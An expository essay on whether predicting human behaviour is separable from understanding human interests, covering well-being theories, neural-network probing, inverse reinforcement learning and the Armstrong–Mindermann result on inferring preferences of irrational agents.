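# Is predicting human behaviour separable from understanding human interests?

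## What does it mean to predict people without understanding what they want?

Many computer systems predict what people will do. A recommender system, the software that picks what appears in a social media feed or video app, estimates which items a user will click on. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, estimates which word a human writer would put next, and developers then train it further on which answers people approve of. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all asked, in different terms, whether someone can predict people well without understanding what they want or what is good for them.

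*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders food to match. In many ways it works. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of something new to the owner that he turns out to like. But he has a weakness for Doritos and will finish any bag within reach. Before he bought the pantry, he had compromised by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces these with large bags, because he eats those too, and then orders more. He ends up eating far more crisps than he wants to, and would be half glad if somebody took the pantry away.

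Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the manufacturer profits only if owners enjoy the pantry in the long run, so greed does not explain the result. Bad forecasts do not explain it either, since the owner does eat the crisps. More data of the same sort would improve the forecast of what he eats without correcting the mistake.

### Preferences and interests

Behaviour prediction means estimating what a person will do, say, click or approve of in a given situation. Steering means choosing outputs because of the reaction they will cause, whether or not anyone intended it. The pantry does both. It forecasts what the owner will eat and stocks the shelves accordingly, which changes how much he eats, though nobody at the factory planned this effect.

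"Preference" can mean several things, and the pantry's owner has good reason to keep them apart. His revealed preferences are what his choices suggest he wants, in this case large bags. His stated preferences are what he says he wants. His reflective preferences are what he would want if he were informed and thinking calmly. The last two often agree, but people also misreport their wishes or lack the relevant facts. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use "preferences" to mean roughly the reflective ones, which they concede nobody can hope to measure directly. They call inferring wants from behaviour the "revealed preference assumption", and their example is a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it.

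A person's interests are whatever makes their life go better for them. Philosophers usually call this well-being and disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts the standard theories into three families.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The simplest version counts whatever someone wants now. But an angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub may want, at that moment, to shoot himself in retaliation, and he would plainly be better off putting the gun down. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life also fails, because a harmless, free and highly addictive drug that gave no pleasure would create and satisfy a strong desire every morning. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life solves the drug problem, but a monk raised in a monastery since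 early childhood may prefer to stay only because he doesn't know what else there is. On the informed desire account, the best life is therefore the one a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A famous problem case is John Rawls's brilliant mathematician who, fully informed, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be best for her, while others take the case as a refutation.

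Hedonists hold that only experience matters, and that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended mainly on how long and how intense it was. Robert Nozick objected by asking whether you would plug yourself for life into a machine that gave you the experience of writing a great novel, or of anything else you valued, while you lay there doing nothing. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Hedonists can answer that such intuitions are unreliable.

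The remaining family, objective list theories, counts certain things as good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. Critics call this élitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid view, in which friendship benefits a person only if they also enjoy or want it. Others respond by adding autonomy to the list. Also, a theory about what is good for people does not by itself justify imposing it on them.

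The choice of theory hardly matters in the pantry's case, because the owner would on reflection want fewer crisps, feels worse for eating so many, and is less healthy as a result. It matters more for what a machine would have to find out. On a desire theory, facts about a person's interests are largely facts about their mind, whereas on an objective list theory a system could have a complete account of someone's wishes without having one of what is good for them.

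Economists had a practical reason to pass over these distinctions. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but purchases are easy to observe, so they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences and to infer preferences from choices. Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that this uses a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their view of what should be done and their actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for the differences among these "must be a bit of a fool". People act out of sympathy, when another's suffering makes them feel worse. They also act out of commitment, when they do what they think is right even though it leaves them worse off, and an observer who equates choice with welfare will wrongly conclude that they benefited.

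In a smaller example of Sen's, retold in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a guest declines the last apple on the table but would have taken one if there had been two. Going by choices alone, the guest prefers no apple to an apple and also an apple to no apple, which fails the standard test of consistency in revealed preference theory. Good manners explain the guest's choices. A defender of the theory can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "one apple of two" as different options, but that already relies on knowing about manners. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Choices are still evidence of wants, but only to someone who has some idea of why people choose as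 they do.

### When a model represents something

Engineers often call any internal state of a neural network a "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this makes the word nearly empty, and proposes stricter conditions. These test whether the information can be decoded from the model's internal states, affects the output, and carries over to new tasks.

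The usual tool for decoding is a probe. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* describes how a researcher collects activations for many inputs and labels each input with some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well on inputs held back from its training, the activations carry information about the property.

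Harding proposes testing whether the model uses that information by removing it from the activations, while changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the model performs worse.

A representation, unlike a memorised list, can be applied to new cases. Someone with a map of Toronto can find the way between any two points in the city, whereas a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time, against 13% when the experimenters had scrambled the pairs. They then shifted every pair so that each code had an unfamiliar name but the distances between colours stayed the same. The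 model still scored 36%, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised pairs. By the same standard, a pantry that represented its owner's wish to eat less junk would respond to that wish when a new brand of biscuit came on the market, while one that only had a record of Doritos would not.

Even when a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information to produce its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The network divides the picture into patches and keeps a separate set of activations for each, plus one for a summary position that supplies the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang took those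 activations from a picture with two objects and put them into the network while it was processing a picture with one, the answer did not change. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object patches, yet swapping their activations flipped the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary position has already collected what it needs by the final layers, so the count still present in the patches no longer affects the answer.

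Language models show the same gap in a less extreme form. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of component features and deleted some of those that a probe for truth relied on most. Up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped when its own answer was also sensitive to the deleted features, compared with 6% when it was not. Older work found that networks also pick up information they have no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on sentences that were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and could still decode tense about 80% of the time. Much of that information came from ready-made word vectors the models started with. Decoding what a user wants from a chatbot's activations therefore doesn't establish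 whether the chatbot's replies depend on that information.

### Three questions

Data about behaviour do not by themselves determine what a person wants. Suppose two men each finish a large bag of crisps every evening, and one is content while the other wishes he could stop. Their pantries hold identical records, so no analysis of those records can tell the two men apart. A proof shows that even complete data on behaviour are not enough to determine wants without assumptions about how people turn wants into actions. Kleinberg and colleagues would take those assumptions from psychology.

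The representation question is whether a model that predicts behaviour well comes to represent what people want. Suppose a man wants to cut down on crisps but eats any that are in front of him. The rule "if there are crisps, he will eat them" predicts his behaviour almost perfectly without including his wish to cut down. A model could therefore fail to represent what he wants even if it had plenty of evidence about it. If he had typed his wish into his pantry's settings, the rule would still predict his eating just as well without that information.

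The use question is whether a system that represents a person's interests acts on them. A con artist may know that his victim is lonely, worries about money and wants to leave something to her grandchildren, and design his fraud around those facts. His grasp of her interests passes every test for representation, including the one about affecting output, since he would tell a different victim a different story, but he gives her interests no weight. "Use" therefore has a narrower sense here than in Harding's test. Acting on someone's interests means choosing what to do because it serves them. Yetman makes a similar point about maps. A traveller who always lines up the compass rose backwards still has a map, even though he will reliably get lost.

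Serving someone's interests does not require representing them either. A padlock on the crisp cupboard would do the owner some good.

### What the training signals score

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve a score. People's interests do not appear directly in any of the three scores that matter most here.

Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, the model receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the model predicted what people wrote. A great deal of what people write is about what they want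 and why, so text is much richer evidence than a pantry's records, but helping the writers does not reduce the loss.

Recommender systems learn from engagement, recorded reactions such as clicks, viewing time, likes and replies. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the design behind most feeds. The platform records which posts a user has reacted to, trains a model to estimate how likely the user is to react to each new post, and ranks the posts by that estimate. The model scores well when the predicted reaction happens. A click made in irritation counts the same as one made with pleasure, unless the platform records something that distinguishes them.

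After training on text, a model usually learns to imitate example dialogues, and then to favour the better of two candidate answers, as judged by people or by another AI (Laubrock 2026, *Represented but misread*). Many developers train a separate preference model to predict which answer people will rate higher, and use its predictions as the score. These later stages may change what a model does with information more than they change the information itself. In every model Laubrock tested, probes could tell whether negated statements were true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Several of the models trained only on raw text did not use this information in their answers, but did after the later training. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the later training made the answers worse on average.

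The ratings measure how people judge a reply when they read it. Someone comparing two replies about a mole on their arm may well prefer the reassuring one, which then gets the higher score regardless of what a doctor later finds.

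## Can a person's wants be worked out from their behaviour?

A researcher who wanted to tell the contented crisp-eater from the one who wishes he could stop would probably start by collecting more data. She could follow both men to shops and parties, and see what they do when somebody offers them carrots. Even if she could eventually predict what each man would do in any situation, she might still not know what they want. Computer scientists have worked on the problem of inferring wants from behaviour since the late 1990s, under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

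### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A program then searches for a good policy, a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. The optimal policy produces the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1.

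Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from an agent's observed behaviour to its reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and characterised all the reward functions that would make its policy optimal. In the simple case where rewards depend only on the agent's current state, the condition is that for every action *a*

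(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of the states, and I is the identity matrix. P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the agent follows its policy, and Pₐ holds the same probabilities when it takes action *a*. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means that the agent cannot expect more reward by departing from its policy, even for a single step.

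Many reward functions meet this condition. One that gives every state zero always does, because it makes every choice equally good. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because the second set only shifts and rescales the first.

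Other ambiguity comes from observing behaviour in too few situations. A mouse that always turns left in a maze may want the cheese at the end of the left arm, or it may like the left arm for some other reason. An experimenter can find out by moving the cheese. Amin and Singh proved that if an observer can change an agent's surroundings at will, a small number of such experiments is enough to learn everything about the agent's rewards that optimal behaviour can reveal, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

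Economists ran into the same difficulty separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices depend on their rewards, their patience and their beliefs about what will happen, and that different combinations of these can produce the same choices. Someone who never goes to the dentist may dislike dental treatment, care little about the future, or doubt that check-ups help. An observer who already knows the rewards can sometimes work out the beliefs instead. For example, a server in a match gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, so their choice of serve is evidence of what they think will work. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and infer the rewards.

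Using any of these methods means assuming that people choose well, or that they do so except for random mistakes. A man who finishes crisps he wishes he had left alone does not fit this assumption.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that people choose well. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, the process, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into a policy π:

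*p*(R) = π

The observer can see π and has to work out both *p* and R. This is a little like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say which two they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows a person's surroundings completely and knows his whole policy, meaning what he would do in every situation he could be in, including those in which somebody is manipulating him. She can already predict all his behaviour, so watching him longer would teach her nothing. They then ask what this perfect prediction implies about his wants.

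Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner *p* such that *p*(R) = π. To prove this, let *p* be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(R) = π for any R, so an observer who knows π perfectly still cannot rule out any reward function. Experiments like those that settled the question about the mouse no longer help, because π already includes the results of every possible experiment.

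A planner that ignores its owner's wants is a strange thing, but less strange planners cause the same trouble. Take a man who, like the owner of the smart pantry, buys small bags of crisps and finishes any bag that is open. Only two situations matter. In the shop he can buy a small bag or a large one, and he buys the small one. At home with an open bag he can finish it or put it away, and he finishes it. Here are three accounts of him:

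| | Greedy account | Lapse account | Reversed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the planner chooses | Takes the action with the highest reward | Takes the highest reward, except that it always finishes an open bag | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Reward for buying a small bag | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for buying a large bag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for finishing an open bag | 1 | 0 | −1 |
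| Reward for putting an open bag away | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted act in the shop | Buys small | Buys small | Buys small |
| Predicted act with an open bag | Finishes it | Finishes it | Finishes it |
| Best thing a helper could do | Buy small bags and leave them open | Buy small bags and put them away once open | Buy large bags and put them away once open |

On the greedy account, the man does what he likes. On the lapse account, he shops sensibly but can't stop eating. On the reversed account, he always acts against his wants, and would really like to buy a large bag and leave it unfinished. All three accounts predict the same behaviour but lead to different advice.

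Suppose the lapse account is true, so a helper could earn the man at most 2 points. A helper who believed the greedy account would buy the right bag but leave it open, earning him 1 point. A helper who believed the reversed account would buy the wrong bag and put it away, also earning him 1 point. In this example, taking the man's choices at face value helps him no more than assuming he is always mistaken.

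Most people would pick the lapse account, largely because he buys small bags, and they would expect somebody who enjoyed finishing bags to buy bigger ones. That inference assumes that he foresees in the shop what he will do at home, and that he doesn't simply like small bags. Under the greedy account, he has a separate liking for small bags, which is odd but doesn't make any prediction wrong.

Asking him does not help either, because his answer is one more action that the policy already covers. If he says he wishes he could stop, a defender of the greedy account can add a row in which saying so earns 1 point. A researcher who believes him is assuming that he reports his wants correctly, which is often a good assumption but not one she got from watching him.

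A helper who has no idea what the person wants can do a lot of damage, and Armstrong and Mindermann put a figure on it. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses by comparison with the best possible policy for the same reward function. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

so there is always some reward function for which the helper does at least half as badly as anybody could do in any case. The reason for the half is easiest to see with two buttons, each worth somewhere between −1 and 1. The worst possible mistake is to press a button worth −1 when the other was worth 1, which loses 2 points. A helper who knows nothing can toss a coin, and then loses 1 point on average in that situation. No other method has a better worst case.

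The bound comes from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. One reviewer of an earlier draft for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, thought this part contained little new and called the paper's treatment of simplicity its main novel contribution.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists commonly prefer the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could distinguish the two theories. Physicists would reject the angels as needlessly complicated, but using the angel theory to plan a space mission would do no harm, because its predictions are correct. A wrong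 theory of what a person wants can also make correct predictions, but it can do great harm once a machine acts on it.

A preference for simple theories might at least pick out the right one. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three explanations that they call degenerate:

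- A planner that always produces π, together with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, together with the negative of those rewards.

The greedy and reversed columns of the crisps table are examples of the last two.

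All three are about as short as any explanation can be. Adding a brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest pair that produces π into a program for π. A few more lines of code turn that program into any of the degenerate explanations, so each is longer than the shortest pair by at most a small constant.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation of someone's behaviour that people would find reasonable has to list when the person goes wrong and how badly. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to separate this effect from their taste for each product. It would also have to take sides where people disagree about what is rational. When Slovic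 and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over gambles, different people defended different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture, and their support for it is mostly qualitative. Their result about opposites is better supported. If both the rewards in an explanation and the planner's use of them are reversed, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. So even if the sensible explanation of a person were the simplest, an explanation on which they want the exact opposite would be almost as simple.

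### How far the argument reaches

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stood for the correct account of human wants, which would make that account the simplest by far. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, have short programs. They set no upper limit on the length these operations add. The reviewer for NIPS objected to a similar gap in the draft, because a large enough constant for the added length would make the result meaningless. This seems a minor worry for ordinary programming languages, because the operations take a few lines, while a complete description of how a human being would behave in every situation would be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the degenerate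 explanations remain simple if the measure of simplicity counts running time as well as length.

A better objection is that if people really do have wants and really do plan, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may well contain parts that correspond to those wants, because storing a want once takes less space than listing all its effects. A degenerate explanation built from that program would then have the wants hidden inside it. This is plausible, but an observer would still have to recognise them, and she couldn't tell from the program's length which part was a want and which was a habit or a fear.

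Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the point with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Both explanations fit this choice, but the rewards they assign to Alice are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. A neuroscientist studying Alice's brain would first have to find out which brain activity corresponds to which part of her reasoning.

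One could also watch Alice play a hand where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice this would probably reveal her motive. They add that this is because we already assume a great deal about how people work.

Some of those assumptions are facts about human beings. The theorem allows any planner, including one that reasons perfectly on Mondays and backwards on Tuesdays, which no human brain does. Another NIPS reviewer complained that a paper about human irrationality contained no experiments on humans. Psychology can narrow the range of planners. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people underestimate how long their tasks will take. But a psychologist who calls this a bias has already assumed that the people in the experiment wanted to finish on time. Some researchers hope to avoid such judgements by treating apparent biases as good solutions for a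 brain with limited computing power, in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this substitutes evolution's goals for the person's own.

People regularly infer what others want, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

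Shared assumptions about what people want can be useful even when they are inaccurate. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants watched another player choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points, and tried to predict the next choice. Their predictions fitted a model in which people start with a guess about what others generally want and revise it after every choice they see. Participants were right to start by assuming that self-interest dominates, as the choosers gave their own points roughly nine times the weight they gave a stranger's. But participants also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, while the choosers' decisions suggested the opposite. This finding about the choosers itself assumes that people choose an option more often the more they value it.

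The shared assumptions are probably enough for the man with the crisps, because nearly everybody, including him, would say that finishing the bag is the mistake. They help less when people disagree about what a mistake is, or when a machine lacks those assumptions. A commenter under Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. A machine could learn from such cases that people's habits may conflict with their real preferences. It could then infer that people really want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since anybody who tried it would start to behave as if they wanted it.

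A more radical possibility is that people have no fixed reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people mostly act by completing patterns they have picked up from those around them, and that maximising one's own benefit is just one of the scripts a society can teach. The paper claims that this view explains everything that theories of preference explain, but with fewer assumptions, so Occam's razor favours it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this view is close to the explanation with zero rewards and a planner that simply produces the behaviour. It may be right about much of what people do, but a helper could not use it to decide what to do with the crisps, and the man who wants to eat fewer of them would still want that.

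### Assuming a planner

Inferring rewards in practice requires an assumption about the planner. Apart from perfect optimality, the most popular assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and behaving optimally from then on. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably. The model allows only for mistakes that become rarer as they lose the person more reward.

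Many human mistakes follow a pattern. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes only that her errors are random can't tell whether she meant to finish earlier or later than she did. If she misses her deadlines this way every term, the observer will start to think that she likes missing them.

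*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how accurate an assumption about a person's planner, the process that turns their rewards into behaviour, has to be. An observer assumes one planner while the person uses another, and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed planner. The assumption is robust if this reward function is always close enough to the person's true rewards, for example because it ranks every possible policy in the same order. Robustness is essential for learning what a skilled worker wants, but an engineer who only wants a robot to imitate the worker may not need it, since a wrong reward function can still lead to good imitation.

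An observer who assumes that a person acts perfectly optimally can be misled by any error in that assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later and more general paper, also finds this. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is safer, because an observer with the wrong value of β will still rank all policies correctly. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong picture of how the person's actions lead to outcomes.

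Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the errors and found that a very slight mistake about the planner can produce a very large mistake about the rewards. This can happen with the discount rate. Suppose a person gains a reward of γΦ(s′) for entering a new state s′ and loses Φ(s) for leaving the old state s, where Φ is any function of the state. The gains and losses cancel out along every path, so they don't affect behaviour and the observer can't detect them. If she uses a slightly different discount rate γ′, she will wrongly treat γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as having no effect on behaviour. The error is (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because behaviour puts no limit on the size of Φ. These are worst cases, and an observer who can rule out peculiar reward functions in advance may do much better.

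When the observer does know the planner, a biased person can be easier to read than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with prizes on the far side. A rational person keeps away whichever prize they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for their favourite, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which prize they want.

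### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead of assuming them. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around a grid with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents planned perfectly, some saw only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risks. Half also made random errors. A neural network then had to learn both how each agent planned and what that agent wanted.

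Shah and colleagues tried to escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that an agent plans in the same way in similar surroundings. Even under that assumption, an agent that seeks rewards behaves identically to one that avoids the opposite rewards, so they added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the observer was given the agent's rewards in 7,000 tasks, used them to learn how the agent plans, and then inferred its rewards in another 1,000. In the other, the observer was given none of the rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. The researchers built in this assumption by first training the observer's network to imitate a perfect planner and then letting it adjust.

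They scored each method by the share of the available reward one could collect by acting on the inferred wants. The methods that learned the agent's biases averaged 89.5% with known rewards for some tasks and about 86% with the near-optimal start. Networks that treated every agent as Boltzmann-rational scored 79.7%, and networks that treated every agent as optimal scored 67%. Learning the biases helped, but using a neural network as the planner reduced accuracy. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 86%. The same formula scored less than 9% when the agent was otherwise rational but made random errors.

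When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start, the network that learned the planner and rewards together from scratch predicted behaviour best of all. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the rational agent's actions, compared with 62% to 64% for the other learned planners. Yet acting on the rewards it had inferred earned only 2.6% of the available reward. That score was the same for every kind of agent, which suggests that the network had put what it learned into the planner and almost nothing into the rewards. Training had produced something very like a degenerate explanation, although nobody had set out to produce one. By contrast, the exact formula earned 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the actions. Several actions were often equally good, however, which makes any prediction score hard to raise.

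These were simulations with simple, artificial agents, and Shah and colleagues say the work would need to move on to real people. They also think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine the assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks.

### Watching someone who is still learning

People often don't know what they like until they have tried it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a recommender system whose user is still finding out which films they enjoy. The user's early choices are poor evidence of their tastes, and the system has to allow for this without knowing how much the user has learned.

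In one version of the problem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the user's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, so that in the long run the user chooses about as well as if they had known their tastes from the start. The system can then find the user's favourite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. In general, it can't learn anything else about their tastes. A user who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may like all films equally and have settled on thrillers by chance. The system couldn't tell which, however much more they watched. The difference matters if it has to suggest something else when the thrillers run out.

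The system can learn much more if the user's choices follow the Boltzmann rule. Such a user still sometimes chooses inferior options, but chooses them less often the worse they are. Suppose β is 1 and somebody watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. The difference in reward between two genres is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so thrillers are worth ln 2 (about 0.7) more than comedies, and comedies ln 3 (about 1.1) more than horror. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the user learns fast enough, the average error of such estimates shrinks as the number of observed choices grows.

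This inference depends entirely on the added assumption. Under the same rule, a man who finishes 95% of the bags he opens must value finishing a bag far above putting it away, whatever he thinks about it the next morning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule leaves out the limits on human reasoning.

### Fitting wants and mistakes together

The standard statistical approach to two unknowns is to estimate both and track how far one can stand in for the other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies this approach to three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games against a scripted partner: contributing to a common fund, paying to avert a shared loss, and drawing on a resource that could run out.

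Abels and colleagues represented a model's preferences as the weights it gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on an imaginary environment. Five more numbers described its possible errors: choosing imprecisely, discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating its last move and choosing at random. A small contribution to the common fund might come from selfishness or short-sightedness, so the method assigns each explanation a probability in proportion to how well it fits all the choices. To stop errors from explaining everything, they gave a higher starting probability to explanations in which the player is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues relied on a stronger form of this assumption to get their networks to work.

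The joint model predicted choices in new situations better than versions that assumed optimal planning or allowed fewer kinds of mistake. A model fitted to one game kept some of its predictive value in the others. Abels and colleagues also ran a check that is hard to do with people, instructing each language model to adopt particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Over 23 sets of priorities, the correlation between instructed and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game.

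The estimates were less reliable for single cases. Models told to care only about the environment should have received an environmental weight of 1. Their average estimated weight was 0.985 in the game about averting a loss, 0.879 in the common-fund game, and only 0.423 in the game about the shared resource. In that last game, restraint protects the environment and can also raise the player's own earnings, so players who care about either one will sometimes make the same moves. The method may have confused the two motives, or the models may not have followed their instructions.

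The estimates also changed with the kind of question when the models were given no instructions. In fifteen sets of one-off choices of the sort economists use to measure preferences, all three models appeared to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in every game they appeared to care almost entirely about their own. Abels and colleagues don't treat either result as the truth about what the models want.

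## Does accurate prediction require a model of what people want?

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the network that best predicted the agents' moves inferred almost nothing useful about their rewards. But those agents moved around small grids, and people face far more varied situations. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have given different reasons to think that anyone who predicts people well enough must form a model of what they want.

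Their reasons form one argument. People's wants are among the causes of what they do. People also meet too many different situations for anyone to store the right prediction for each, so a predictor has to rely on something more compact. It could rely on people's habits, but these change when circumstances do, while the wants behind them often stay the same. A predictor that stays accurate through enough changes must therefore have a model of people's wants.

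### Predicting people from physics alone

People usually predict each other by thinking about beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional stance. You treat someone as a rational agent and work out what they ought to believe, given what they could have noticed. Then you work out what they ought to want, and expect them to act on those beliefs to get it. Dennett's list of basic desires includes survival, food, comfort, entertainment and anything the person believes to be good for them. A desire for something harmful needs a special explanation.

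Predictions from the intentional stance are often vague about details. You can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but you might be confident that he won't buy utilities today. In chess, it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

A rival method is to ignore beliefs and desires and calculate what the particles in people's bodies will do. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's thought experiment about Martians who can do this for all of Wall Street. They see clouds of particles instead of brokers and bids, yet they correctly predict the closing value of the Dow Jones share index days in advance.

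Dennett argues that these Martians could still miss something real. They might predict every movement of a broker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if another broker had placed it. Martians who don't realise this have failed to see what all these ways of ordering shares have in common.

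He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch a woman answer the phone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is bringing his boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

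The Martians predict perfectly without a model of what people want, so accurate prediction doesn't require one. But with such a model, prediction needs much less information and calculation, and any real predictor has limited amounts of both.

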